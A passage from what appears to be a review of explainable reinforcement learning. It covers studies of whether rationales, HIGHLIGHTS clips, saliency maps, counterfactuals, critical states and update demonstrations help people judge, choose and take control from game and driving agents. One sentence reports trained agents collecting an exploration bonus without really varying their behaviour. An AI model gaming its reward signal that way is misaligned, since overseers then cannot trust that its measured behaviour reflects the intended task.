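Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, tested what happens when robots behave identically and only their explanations differ. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing. All three used the same policy and took the same actions, but each came with a different commentary:

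- A rationale in words, such as that the robot had to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- A bare statement of the action, such as "I will stand still".
- A list of unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the policy's estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring, but nobody told the participants this.

The researchers compared 96 students on an undergraduate AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. Participants ranked the robots from first to third on several questions, with no ties allowed. In the table, "level" means the difference was not significant.

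| Question | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot's ability | Rationale first, action and numbers level | Rationale and action level, numbers last |
| Intelligence | Rationale first, numbers second, action last | All level |
| Understandability | Rationale first, action second, numbers last | Rationale and action level, numbers last |
| Willingness to give it another chance | Rationale first, action and numbers level | Rationale and action level, numbers last |

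The rationales gave the AI students confidence in the robot, while the other group had just as much confidence in a robot that only announced its moves. Some people in that group found the announcements reassuring because the robot did what it had announced.

AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the bare statements, yet judged the robot with the numbers more intelligent. Their odds of ranking it higher for confidence were also about twice those of the other group. One student thought this robot "should theoretically succeed more than the others", although all three robots did the same thing. Many students thought they could use the numbers to diagnose faults later. A few worked out that the robot took the action with the highest number, but even they could not learn from the numbers why one action was worth more than another.

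Among people without an AI background, the numbers lowered confidence but not the robot's ranking for intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Training in AI did not protect people from reading too much into the numbers, and may have made them more likely to do so. But the two groups also differed in other ways, since one was made up of university students and the other of paid online workers.

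It is reasonable to trust a person more when they explain an action well. The same mind chose the action and explained it, so we learn something about how they will act next time. But a separate language network wrote the robot's rationales, so they were not evidence that the robot would handle the next boulder better.

Ehsan and colleagues had no group without explanations, and rankings indicate only which robot people preferred, so the study cannot show whether any of the explanations raised trust overall. It does show that people's confidence in an agent can depend on the form of its explanations even when its ability stays the same.

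### Explanations that mention a goal

Viewers of the Frogger videos liked signs of planning, and people seem to respond similarly to explanations of driving. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car was doing. Separate questions covered why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, how its surroundings influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations.

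Raters scored how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, and how much they agreed that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the self-driving car". Of all the features they rated, mention of goals best predicted both agreement with the trust statement and the perceived quality of the explanation. Quality ratings did not depend on whether the people who wrote the explanations had believed that the car drove itself or had a human driver.

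This does not show that adding a goal to an explanation raises trust. The same people rated the mention of goals and the trust statement, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on both. Comparing the instructions given to the writers is a cleaner test. Explanations written in answer to the question about goals scored only slightly higher on trust than those about what might have changed (a coefficient of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.09). However, writers often mixed different kinds of explanation, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

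The trust statement comes closer to measuring calibrated trust than most survey questions do, because it is about knowing when to trust the car. But it measures people's opinion of their own judgment, and Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether raters could predict what the car would do. The people who wrote the explanations had only watched an animation and had no access to a driving policy.

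A stated goal can be plausible and still be wrong. "The car stopped to keep the pedestrians safe" would be just as convincing if the car had stopped only to avoid damage to itself. A passenger who believed the explanation might then expect the car to swerve into a wall to save someone.

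## Choosing the better of two game agents

People who watched the three robots cross the lava field preferred some to others, although all three behaved identically. A more demanding test uses agents that differ in ability, so there is a right answer. In an agent-comparison task, participants see explanations of two agents, usually short videos, and choose which one they would want to play for them. The researchers have already measured both agents' average scores, so they can mark each choice right or wrong. Guessing would be right half the time.

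A single trust rating cannot show whether an explanation helps people choose the better agent. Suppose people rate a strong agent 4.5 out of 7 and a weak one 4.0, and an explanation raises both ratings by 1.5. People would still choose as before, because the gap is still half a point. If the explanation raised the weak agent's rating more than the strong one's, they would choose the strong agent less often.

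Signal detection theory gives the same result. If d′ is the distance between people's impressions of the better and the worse agent, the share of right choices is

P(right choice) = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ reverses the function z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. A d′ of 0 gives 50% and a d′ of 1 gives about 76%. Improving both impressions equally leaves d′, and so the choices, unchanged.

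The task only tests whether users can tell which agent is better, though, so someone could pass by picking the better of two reckless drivers without realizing that both are reckless. Users may still need explanations when the agents' scores are known, because tests do not cover every situation. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) points out that users also have different priorities. Some buyers of a self-driving car will want the safest one, while others will give up a little safety for speed.

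### How a HIGHLIGHTS summary is built

Most of these studies use policy summaries, and most of the summaries come from an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018. It looks for moments when the agent's choice of action matters a lot. To find them, it uses the agent's Q-values, the estimates of future reward that baffled many viewers of the robot with the numbers. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe the procedure:

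1. Run the agent through many games (50 in the original experiments).
2. Score the importance of each state s, meaning each moment in the game, by the spread of the agent's Q-values: I(s) = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value.
3. Keep the highest-scoring states, five in the original, and cut a clip around each so that viewers see what led up to it and what followed.
4. Drop near-duplicates. A version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

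In an invented example, an agent at a junction with a ghost on one side values going left at 40 and going right at 5. The importance is the gap between the two values, 35, so the scene is a good candidate. In an empty corridor, the agent might value going forward at 40 and turning back at 38, and the gap of 2 would probably keep the scene out. A related approach picks out "critical states" to help people decide when to take control from an agent.

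Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with three Ms. Pacman agents they had trained for different lengths of time. Across two experiments with 88 people in total, participants picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with randomly chosen ones. Removing near-duplicate clips helped further with the two agents closest in ability.

### What a weak agent's summary might leave out

The importance score comes from the agent's own estimates, and a weak agent may be weak because those estimates are wrong. For example, an agent that has never learned that ghosts are deadly might value moving towards one at 20 and moving away at 19. The gap is only 1, so the summary omits the scene in which the agent walks into the ghost and dies. The score can also be too high. If the agent hardly ever tried some action during training, that action's Q-value may be stuck at an arbitrary number like −30.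 A dull moment in a safe corridor then gets a very high score and takes one of the five places in the summary.

Huber and colleagues faced the second problem. Their version of Pacman had nine actions, some of which overlapped, such as "left" and "up-left". Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, so the lowest Q-value was probably uninformative. They changed the formula to use the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values.

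The new formula also has a weakness. If "left" and "up-left" both escape a ghost and every other action is fatal, the top two values are almost equal and the scene scores close to zero. Nor does the formula help when the agent fails to recognise danger.

It is unclear whether this misleads anyone. Researchers could test it directly by showing people two summaries of the same weak agent, one based on the agent's own values and one on a strong agent's values, and checking whether the first led people to overrate the agent. Neither Huber and colleagues nor Amitai and Amir ran such a test. The 2018 results are mildly reassuring, since the agent with the least training presumably had the least accurate values, and HIGHLIGHTS still helped people avoid it.

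Some evidence suggests that people find weak agents harder to understand whatever explanation they get. *xSRL* (2024) asked participants questions about three safe and three unsafe agents in a simulated navigation task. With an explanation that combined a policy summary with details of single decisions, participants answered 77.4% of the questions correctly for the safe agents and 60.37% for the unsafe ones. The gap appeared with the simpler explanations too. The questions about unsafe agents may have been harder. But if the pattern is general, explanations are less informative about weak agents, which are the ones people most need to reject.

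### Pacman agents with clips and saliency maps

Huber and colleagues trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman. One learned from the ordinary game score, one from rewards only for eating power pills, and one from the score with a heavy extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They recruited 133 people online and split them into four groups. Two groups saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and two saw clips drawn at random from the agents' games. One group of each pair also saw green saliency maps laid over the clips.

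Participants first played the game and passed a quiz on the rules. They then described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that mattered most to it. Finally, they compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, earning a 10-cent bonus for each right answer. The researchers blacked out part of the video to hide the score. They dropped 11 people from the comparison task for not watching enough of the videos.

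| Clips | Saliency maps | Right choices | Score for naming important objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw only random clips did hardly better than the 50% expected by chance (95% confidence interval 45% to 64%). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, people chose the better agent significantly more often (p = 0.014). If all three pairs of agents had been equally hard to compare, the improvement would be a rise in d′ from about 0.15 to 0.74.

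Confidence in the comparison task was similar across the four groups, and people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were not significantly more satisfied with them than people who saw random clips (p = 0.147). This is a favourable result for explanations, because people got better at choosing without becoming noticeably more confident, although they still chose the wrong agent three times in ten.

Adding saliency maps to the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips brought no improvement. With random clips, the maps were associated with a rise from 54% to 65%, which was not quite significant (p = 0.062). Most participants never mentioned the maps when they justified their choices, and one said that the green highlighting "didn't seem to help much".

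Some people in the pilot studies misread the saliency maps. They thought an agent was good when its attention was spread over many parts of the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information. In fact, its attention was spread out because it had not yet learned what was important. Reading the maps this way would raise trust in the weaker agent. People with training in AI may do better. Among them, those who saw both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and saliency maps got 2.5 of their three choices right on average, compared with 1.6 for those who saw only the clips, but each group had only four or five such people.

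The last column of the table does not match very closely how well people chose between the agents. Adding saliency maps to random clips halved people's score for naming the important objects, but their choices, if anything, improved. The next study found a mismatch in the other direction.

### Understanding the strategy without choosing better

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) tested counterfactual explanations of Pacman agents. If an agent doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, it may be avoiding a nearby ghost, or it may not have recognised the route. A counterfactual image of the same scene without the ghost, in which the agent takes the shortest route, suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

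To produce such pictures, the researchers adapted an image-editing network of the kind that can turn a photo of a horse into one of a zebra. They sorted game screens by the action the agent took in each, then trained the network to move a screen from one category to another while changing as little as possible, so that the edited screen would make the agent act differently. When the researchers fed the edited screens back to the Pacman agents, the agents took the intended action in only 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method.

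The study compared 30 people who saw only screens and the agents' actions, 28 who also saw counterfactuals from the older method, and 23 who saw counterfactuals from the new one. Each agent's behavior depended mainly on one kind of object, and participants earned a point for each of the three agents whose object they identified. The average score was 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. The difference between the new method and no counterfactuals was significant (p = 0.001).

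Part of that rise may come from how the researchers excluded people. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers removed anyone who had not looked at the counterfactuals. This removed seven people from the new method's group and none from the group without counterfactuals, where the rule could not apply. Even if all seven had scored zero, the new method's group would have averaged about 1.27, so the improvement is probably real.

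Participants then said which agent in each pair should play for them to earn the most points, and which to survive longest. The researchers left out one of the six questions because two agents survived for almost the same time. Participants could see their own descriptions of the agents and the same screens and explanations as before, but the new counterfactuals still did not help them choose (p = 0.852). The test was one-tailed for improvement, so a p-value this far above 0.5 means that people with the new counterfactuals did slightly worse, if anything. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

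The counterfactuals did not inflate people's satisfaction with the explanations either. The average rating was 3.77 out of five without counterfactuals and 3.20 with the older method. The new method led to the best understanding but did not raise satisfaction above that of the group without counterfactuals. Some participants complained about visual glitches in the pictures.

Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing the better agent requires knowledge of the game as well as of the agents. In Pacman, an aggressive agent that dies early can outscore a careful one, because eating four blue ghosts in a row earns 3,000 points (200, 400, 800 and 1,600), as much as 300 ordinary dots. People often assume that the player who survives longest will score the most, so a participant could correctly work out that one agent avoids ghosts and another hunts them, and still choose the wrong one.

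People also learn little about an agent's skill from knowing its goal. A novice and a grandmaster both want to checkmate the opponent, so an accurate explanation of their goals would be the same for both. To rank two agents with the same goal, people have to see how they act in difficult situations.

### Showing where two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir trained three agents to play Frogger that mostly shared a goal. The expert trained for 2,000 rounds and averaged 110,000 points. A mid-range agent had the same rewards but half the training, and averaged 50,000. The third trained as long as the expert but had a limited view of oncoming cars, and averaged 55,000.

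They criticise HIGHLIGHTS for summarising each agent separately. Two competent agents may rate the same moments as most important and act identically in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents play very differently the rest of the time. If the summaries show different scenes, viewers cannot see what each agent would have done in the other's scenes.

Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent and asks the other at every step what it would do. When the two choose different actions, the second agent branches off and plays on by itself for a few steps. The algorithm then compares where the two have ended up:

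importance = |V(state reached by agent 1) − V(state reached by agent 2)|

Here V is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a state is, rescaled because their Q-values may be on different scales. A disagreement is important if both agents' estimates favour the same outcome. This should offer some protection against a weak agent's faulty values, since the other agent's estimates count too. But a scene will still score low if neither agent recognises a danger in it. The algorithm also never shows mistakes that both agents make. It could be used to compare an agent before and after an update.

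Seventy-four people chose the better player in each of three pairs of Frogger agents, using either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS videos. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS videos were significantly more likely to choose correctly for every pair (p ≤ 0.018). The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or satisfaction.

One clip seems to have caused much of the HIGHLIGHTS group's trouble choosing the better agent. It showed the expert frog leaping back and forth between logs, and participants concluded that the expert was "very indecisive" while the mid-range agent had a plan. The expert was scoring more than twice as many points. With five clips per agent, a single odd one can make a summary misleading, whether or not the agent's values are at fault.

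The result is less clear-cut for two reasons. People in the DISAGREEMENTS group watched two videos that each showed both agents, so they may have seen more of each agent than the HIGHLIGHTS group did. The average scores also come from only ten games per agent, which is probably enough to show that the expert was best, but perhaps not that the agent with limited vision (55,000) was better than the mid-range one (50,000).

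In a second experiment, Amitai and Amir asked 45 people to describe agents rather than rank them. The agents drove on a simulated highway, and participants compared two of them on traits such as keeping their distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS had a clear advantage in only one comparison (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. So the method was more reliably helpful for ranking agents than for describing them, roughly the reverse of what happened with counterfactuals.

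### Reward bars

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found that explanations helped people describe agents' priorities. They showed some participants bar charts that split an agent's expected reward into its sources, such as speed and lane changes on a highway or pills and ghosts in Pacman. Participants said which of two sources an agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them. After exclusions, 127 people answered about highway agents and 159 about Pacman agents. In both games, those who saw the bars were significantly more accurate than those who watched videos.

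The bars helped even when an agent's preferences were close. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw reward bars with scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS judged this agent correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random scenes, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% for random videos. Guessing among the three options would be correct 33% of the time. People who saw the bars were more accurate than those who saw the videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

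Septon and colleagues report asking people only about each agent's priorities, not which agent played better, so their study cannot show whether reward bars help people rank agents. Towers and colleagues cite the study alongside their own as evidence of high confidence and poor accuracy. They describe it as asking people which agent's strategy they preferred, but the paper reports no such question.

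That is doubtful, because the bars show how much reward an agent expects, which depends on the rewards its designers chose and on how accurate its predictions are. Another of the highway agents earned 15 points for keeping to the right-hand lane, while no other agent could earn more than 8 for a single behaviour. Its bars could be taller for that reason alone, even if it crashed more often. A weak agent would also look better than it is if it overestimated its future rewards.

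### An agent that relied on a hint

An early study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus et al., 2017), found that saliency maps helped people judge which of two agents was better. The agents played Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The researchers added dots to the screen as a hint for one agent, which came to depend on them. Such an agent is overfit, meaning that it may do well while the dots are there but has not learned to play without them.

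Participants first watched ordinary videos of this agent and a normal one, then videos with saliency maps. After seeing the maps, 58.1% said the normal agent had the more robust strategy, 25.8% chose the overfit one and 16.1% could not tell. In their comments, participants generally said they had switched to the normal agent after noticing that the other one was attending mainly to "the green dots".

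Participants became better at ranking the agents, not only at describing them, though they were judging robustness rather than scores. The evidence is fairly thin. Everyone saw the maps second and no group watched the plain videos twice, so part of the change could be due to watching the agents for longer. Noticing the flaw also did not always lead participants to choose the better agent. After seeing the maps, 67.7% said that the overfit agent was looking at the hint, so at least 9.6% of participants noticed this and still did not pick the normal agent as more robust.

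The maps probably helped here because saliency maps show what an agent is looking at, and that was where the flaw lay. Ordinary videos would not have revealed it if both agents were playing well. In the later Pacman study, the agents differed in strategy and score, and people had to guess what a patch of green meant for either. Counterfactuals have had similarly mixed results. Huber and colleagues report that an earlier study used counterfactuals to help people spot a Space Invaders agent that could not see the laser cannon, because the cannon was the only object that stayed the same in the edited pictures. Counterfactuals did not help people choose among three working Pacman agents.

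### Summaries in words

Language models can now write policy summaries. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had three agents look for a key and unlock a door in a simple grid world. They converted what each agent saw and did into text and asked GPT-4 Turbo to describe the agent's behaviour. They then compared the descriptions with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study of 192 people. One agent opened the door in 93% of its attempts, a short-sighted one in 77%, and one that acted at random never did.

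Participants much preferred the text to the video, and 75.5% said it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when they read or watched a summary and had to say which of three videos showed the same agent, accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents. Admoni and colleagues state in their abstract that the text summaries match or surpass the videos on this task, but their tests show only that they found no significant difference. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate (p = 0.394). This looks like trust inflation, although it occurred with only one of the three agents.

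Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted in certain ways. One had noticed the agent turning at odd moments and wrote that "the summary explains why". But GPT-4 Turbo had access only to a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, not to its policy, so it could only guess at reasons from the agent's behaviour. Experts who checked the summaries mostly agreed with them, giving the individual points an average score of 0.82 out of 1, but they found a few claims that did not match what they had seen, which a reader without the videos could not have spotted.

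Admoni and colleagues did not ask people which agent they would choose. The choice might have been easy, because the text of the summaries covered results as well as behaviour. According to the summaries, the best agent usually finished within 15 to 25 steps with close to the maximum reward, while the random one picked up keys and dropped them again without using them. A user could pick the right agent from those two sentences, mainly because they come close to giving the agents' scores.

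## Taking control from an agent and handing control to it

People usually choose between agents once, before using one, but then have to keep deciding whether to let it act or take control themselves. A passenger in a self-driving car might take the wheel for ten seconds at a difficult junction and then hand control back, and someone playing a game might let an agent finish a level.

Researchers measure reliance through both takeovers and delegation. A takeover is justified if the agent was about to fail and the person could do better, and needless if the agent would have succeeded on its own. If an explanation halves the number of takeovers, people may have stopped interfering needlessly or stopped stepping in when they should.

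Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish delegation from consultation, where people ask an AI for ideas but make the decision themselves. In their experiment, 240 people checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about pictures with a simulated AI, whose accuracy the researchers had fixed for each task. People delegated mainly according to how accurate they believed the AI was, and they revised that belief at roughly half the rate the evidence warranted. They also carried that belief from one task to the next, even though the AI's accuracy changed between tasks. An explanation that makes people overestimate an agent could therefore have a lasting effect on who is in control.

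### Moments when the choice of action matters

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing people how an agent acts in the few situations where its choice of action matters a lot. For example, whether a car drifts slightly left or right matters little on an empty highway, but what it does matters a great deal when the car in front brakes hard.

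They define a critical state as one where the best action is much better than the average action:

max Q(s,a) − mean Q(s,a) > t

Here Q(s,a) is the agent's Q-value for action a in state s, and t is a threshold the researchers choose. The table shows three invented situations for a car with four steering actions.

| Situation | Left | Slightly left | Straight | Right | Average | Best minus average |
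|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 50 | 49 | 48 | 45 | 48 | 2 |
| Stopped car ahead, left lane free | 20 | −10 | −60 | −50 | −25 | 45 |
| Stopped car ahead, both lanes free | 20 | −60 | −60 | 20 | −20 | 40 |

With a threshold of 10, the open road is not critical and the other two situations are. The third situation would score zero under the formula that Huber and colleagues used for Pacman, because its two best actions are equally good. Subtracting the average avoids that problem and reduces the effect of a single bad estimate. If three actions are worth 40 and the agent wrongly values the fourth at −30, the score is 17.5, whereas the original HIGHLIGHTS formula would give 70. With 200 possible actions, as in the driving experiment below, one such mistake would add only 0.35 to the score.

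Huang and colleagues also considered a definition based on what the agent does rather than what it expects, in which a state is critical if the agent almost always picks the same few actions there. This doesn't work for an agent that always picks the same action in a given state, since every state would count as critical. They trained their agents with a method that adds a bonus for acting randomly, so that an agent would learn to favour a few actions only where doing so helped it. The value-based formula was still more reliable, because agents could find ways to collect the bonus without really varying their behaviour.

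People use critical states by comparing the states an agent treats as critical with those they consider critical themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car treats stopping as critical at red lights, at a crosswalk with a pedestrian and at an empty crosswalk. One person might refuse to ride in the car because stopping at an empty crosswalk is plainly wrong. Another might accept the ride but notice that the car seems to respond to crosswalks rather than pedestrians, and be ready to brake if someone crosses elsewhere.

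An agent's critical states can therefore reveal three kinds of fault:

- The agent takes the wrong action in a critical state.
- The agent treats a harmless situation as critical.
- A situation that really is critical is missing from the agent's set.

Policy summaries like HIGHLIGHTS also leave out dangers that the agent doesn't recognise, which the previous section described as a weakness. Huang and colleagues treat the omission as a warning, and think that a user who notices it should take control whenever that situation comes up. But it is hard to notice that something is missing from a handful of pictures.

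### Pong: wrong actions and missing ones

The first experiment tested whether people notice these faults. It used Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Huang and colleagues made up sets of critical states by hand, so that each contained at most one kind of fault. They assigned 72 people to six groups of about 12. Five groups each saw a different set: one without faults, one with a wrong action, one with a missing state, one with a mildly unnecessary spurious state, and one with a clearly unnecessary spurious state. The sixth group was told only that the agent won 95% of its games.

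Participants rated how much they trusted the agent, whether they would use it and whether it needed their help. They also said whether they would take control in each of six game positions. Only two were critical, with the ball close to the agent's paddle.

People who saw a wrong action gave significantly worse ratings on all three questions than people who saw a faultless set (p < 0.0001). Missing and spurious states did not significantly lower the ratings. People who saw these two kinds of fault tended to take control more often in the critical positions, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

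The experiment had so few people in each group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong may be so simple that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt. Someone who sees a paddle reach a ball coming from below may assume that it can also reach one from above. That assumption would be reasonable for a human player, but this agent would probably have missed the ball from above.

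If the same holds for more complicated tasks, critical states will be most useful for exposing agents that recognise a danger but respond badly, and less useful for exposing agents that don't recognise it at all, such as the Pacman agent that never learned that ghosts are deadly.

People were also fairly quick to take control. Almost half of the people who had seen the agent act correctly in similar positions still said they would take over in a critical one. They tended to take over less than people who knew only the win rate, so seeing the critical states may have prevented some needless takeovers.

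### Driving: a bigger gap and fewer takeovers

The second experiment used two agents that Huang and colleagues had trained, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Each agent steered a car along a simulated highway and had to pass slower traffic. To choose which scenes to show, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each agent's driving, took the most critical 10%, sorted these into ten groups of similar scenes and picked the most critical scene from each group.

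Of the sixty participants, a third saw both agents' critical states, a third watched each agent drive for a minute, and a third saw each agent in randomly chosen scenes. All participants then looked at nine traffic scenes, seven of them critical, and rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to take control from each agent.

Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker agent than from the stronger one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction. This result is the main evidence that seeing critical states improves calibration, and it comes from a decision about reliance rather than a general rating of trust.

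However, seeing critical states also made people less likely overall to take control from either agent, whether or not that agent deserved to be left in control. Huang and colleagues present this as a second benefit, because they wanted to build trust as well as calibrate it.

An explanation can improve discrimination between agents and also increase overreliance on the weaker one. As an invented example, suppose that without critical states, 70% of people would take control from either agent in a given scene. With them, 40% would take control from the stronger agent and 55% from the weaker one. People now distinguish between the agents, and d′ rises from 0 to 0.38. But if the weaker agent is about to crash, 45% of people leave it in control, compared with 30% before.

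To tell whether something like this happened in the experiment, we would need to know which scenes had fewer takeovers. The weaker agent failed in at least two of the seven critical scenes, while the stronger one had learned to handle both. Ideally, people would have taken control from the weaker agent in those scenes and left it in control wherever it could cope. The main statistical test combined all seven scenes, so it cannot distinguish well-timed takeovers from general suspicion of the weaker agent.

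Fewer takeovers could still have been an improvement if people had been interfering too much, as they seem to have done in Pong. To settle this, the researchers would have needed to know how well participants could steer, but nobody drove the car. Participants only said what they would do, with no time limit, and a driver with half a second to decide may act differently.

The results for trust ratings were less favourable. People who had seen critical states tended to rate the stronger agent higher, but the difference was not significant. It is not obvious that it should have been, because the weaker agent crashed only about 9% more often (once every 640 time steps, compared with once every 700). Many of the crashes were also unavoidable, because the agents could steer but not brake. If people trusted the two agents almost equally in general but were readier to take over from one of them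 in particular scenes, that would be a good example of what Lee and See call specificity.

Huang and colleagues nonetheless expected people to prefer the agent with more training, because some of the other agent's critical states made no sense. They suspect that such an agent will fail in situations it did not encounter in training, even if its record so far is good. They describe this as a hunch and leave the question open. If they are right, critical states provide information that crash rates do not.

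The result needs repeating with more agents, because the study compared only one pair. The reported p-value may also be too small. The test allowed for some people taking control more readily than others, but apparently not for some people reacting more strongly to the difference between the agents. Leaving this out would overstate the evidence from 20 people answering 14 questions each.

A follow-up, *Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021), reports that critical states helped users understand a robot's policy more quickly when there were many possible situations. It also addresses a limitation of the driving experiment, where the critical states came from each agent's own driving. An agent that always stays in the middle lane will never show what it would do on the hard shoulder. When the robot was going to work in conditions that differed from its training, showing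 "exploratory states", which it would not normally reach, was more effective. This supports showing people unfamiliar situations, but understanding a policy better does not necessarily mean taking control at the right moments.

### Judging an agent after an update

Learning an agent's weaknesses is less useful if the agent then changes. Developers update agents regularly, sometimes using feedback from users, who may assume that an agent they have just corrected has improved. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people could tell when such an agent had not improved.

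Their agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants knew the scoring: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for stepping in lava and −0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent play on one board, marked any action they disagreed with and gave the action they would have preferred. The system had six policies, already trained with different preferences about balls and lava. It compared those similar to the current policy and proposed the one that best matched the participant's corrections so far.

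A policy can match someone's corrections on one board and still do worse on others. For example, if the board has no lava near the agent's route, the corrections contain no information about lava, and the new policy may walk through it. Among participants who received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board the participant had corrected, but only 65% improved its average score across 18 boards.

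The researchers analysed data from 280 people in four groups. The automatic group of 69 people learned that the agent had changed but saw no demonstration. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep:

- 62 people saw the board they had just corrected.
- 76 people saw a board chosen at random.
- 73 people saw a board where the two policies' scores differed most, which Solomon and colleagues call a salient contrast.

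All participants had been told that updates could make the agent worse. When an update did not raise the agent's average score, people who saw the same board again correctly kept the old policy only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the board with the biggest difference (p = 0.0002).

They were at least as likely as the same-board group to accept good updates, so they were not simply rejecting everything. Acceptance of bad updates fell from 58% to 27.3%, which, with no drop in acceptance of good ones, corresponds to a rise in d′ of at least 0.8. This is one of the clearest cases in this literature of an explanation improving calibration, because the researchers scored good and bad updates separately and the improvement came from rejecting the bad ones.

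The people who saw the same board were better than the salient-contrast group at recognising when an update had improved the agent on that board (89.8% vs. 77.7%, p = 0.004). Their mistake was to assume from an accurate replay of one board that the agent would also do better on other boards.

Participants who saw the replay on the same board also liked it. Their average satisfaction was 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the salient contrast and 4.61 for a random board, but these differences were not significant. The same-board group did agree significantly more than the others that the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, and they were right. But a developer who relied on this question would have chosen the demonstration that led people to accept more bad updates.

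It is less clear whether the replay made people more willing to accept updates than they would have been with no demonstration. The group without a demonstration had no choice about updates, so we don't know how many bad ones they would have accepted after only the announcement. The comparison shows that one demonstration was better than another, but it doesn't show that the replay inflated trust.

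The system also needed the true scoring rule to find the board where the two policies' scores differed most. With that rule, it could play both policies on all 18 boards and reject any update that lowered the average score, without asking anyone. Asking people is most useful when nobody can write down exactly what they want, and then the system would have to find the board another way. It could use a scoring rule learned from the user's corrections, but if that rule made the update harmful, it may also lead the system to an unhelpful board. Amitai and Amir's method of finding disagreements uses the agents' own value estimates instead, which can also be wrong.

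Even with the true rule, the most striking board can be misleading. An update could lower the agent's score by one point on each of 17 boards and raise it by ten points on the eighteenth. The average would fall by about 0.4 points, yet the new policy would look much better on the board with the biggest difference. This may explain some of the 27.3% of bad updates that people still accepted.

### Letting the trained agent play

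After the five rounds, participants decided whether they or their trained agent would play a final game, with a bonus that depended on the score. This is a good test of delegation because a poor choice cost them money.

The salient-contrast group delegated most often, significantly more than the random-board group (p = 0.02) but not significantly more than the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the group that saw no demonstration (p = 0.078). These tests were one-sided, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, and none of the three differences would then be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

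The groups were also deciding about different agents. People who had rejected more bad updates ended up with better agents. The average final score was 9.77 in the salient-contrast group, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the group with automatic updates. The salient-contrast group may have delegated more often just because their agents were better. That would be sensible, but it would not mean that the demonstrations had improved their judgment about when to delegate.

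There is some evidence that they were. Within the salient-contrast group, people who delegated had better agents than people who played themselves (p = 0.006), and Solomon and colleagues found no such difference in the other groups. However, they did not report a direct test of whether this difference varied between groups, and a significant result in one group alongside non-significant results in others is weaker evidence than it looks. Their analysis also compares agents with other agents, but whether someone was right to delegate depends on whether the agent would have outscored that person. An excellent player should keep control even if the agent is fairly good.

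On average, participants in every group thought the agent played worse than they did. The salient-contrast group rated it 3.64 and the same-board group rated it 3.13, on a scale where 4 meant equally good. Solomon and colleagues had deliberately made the game easy enough for people to spot the agent's mistakes. In a harder game, people might struggle to correct the agent and to judge how its play compared with their own.

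### Plans that look right

Agents based on language models can describe their plan before they carry it out. A user can read the plan and stop the agent before it spends any money, which should be easier than taking the wheel of a moving car. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo.

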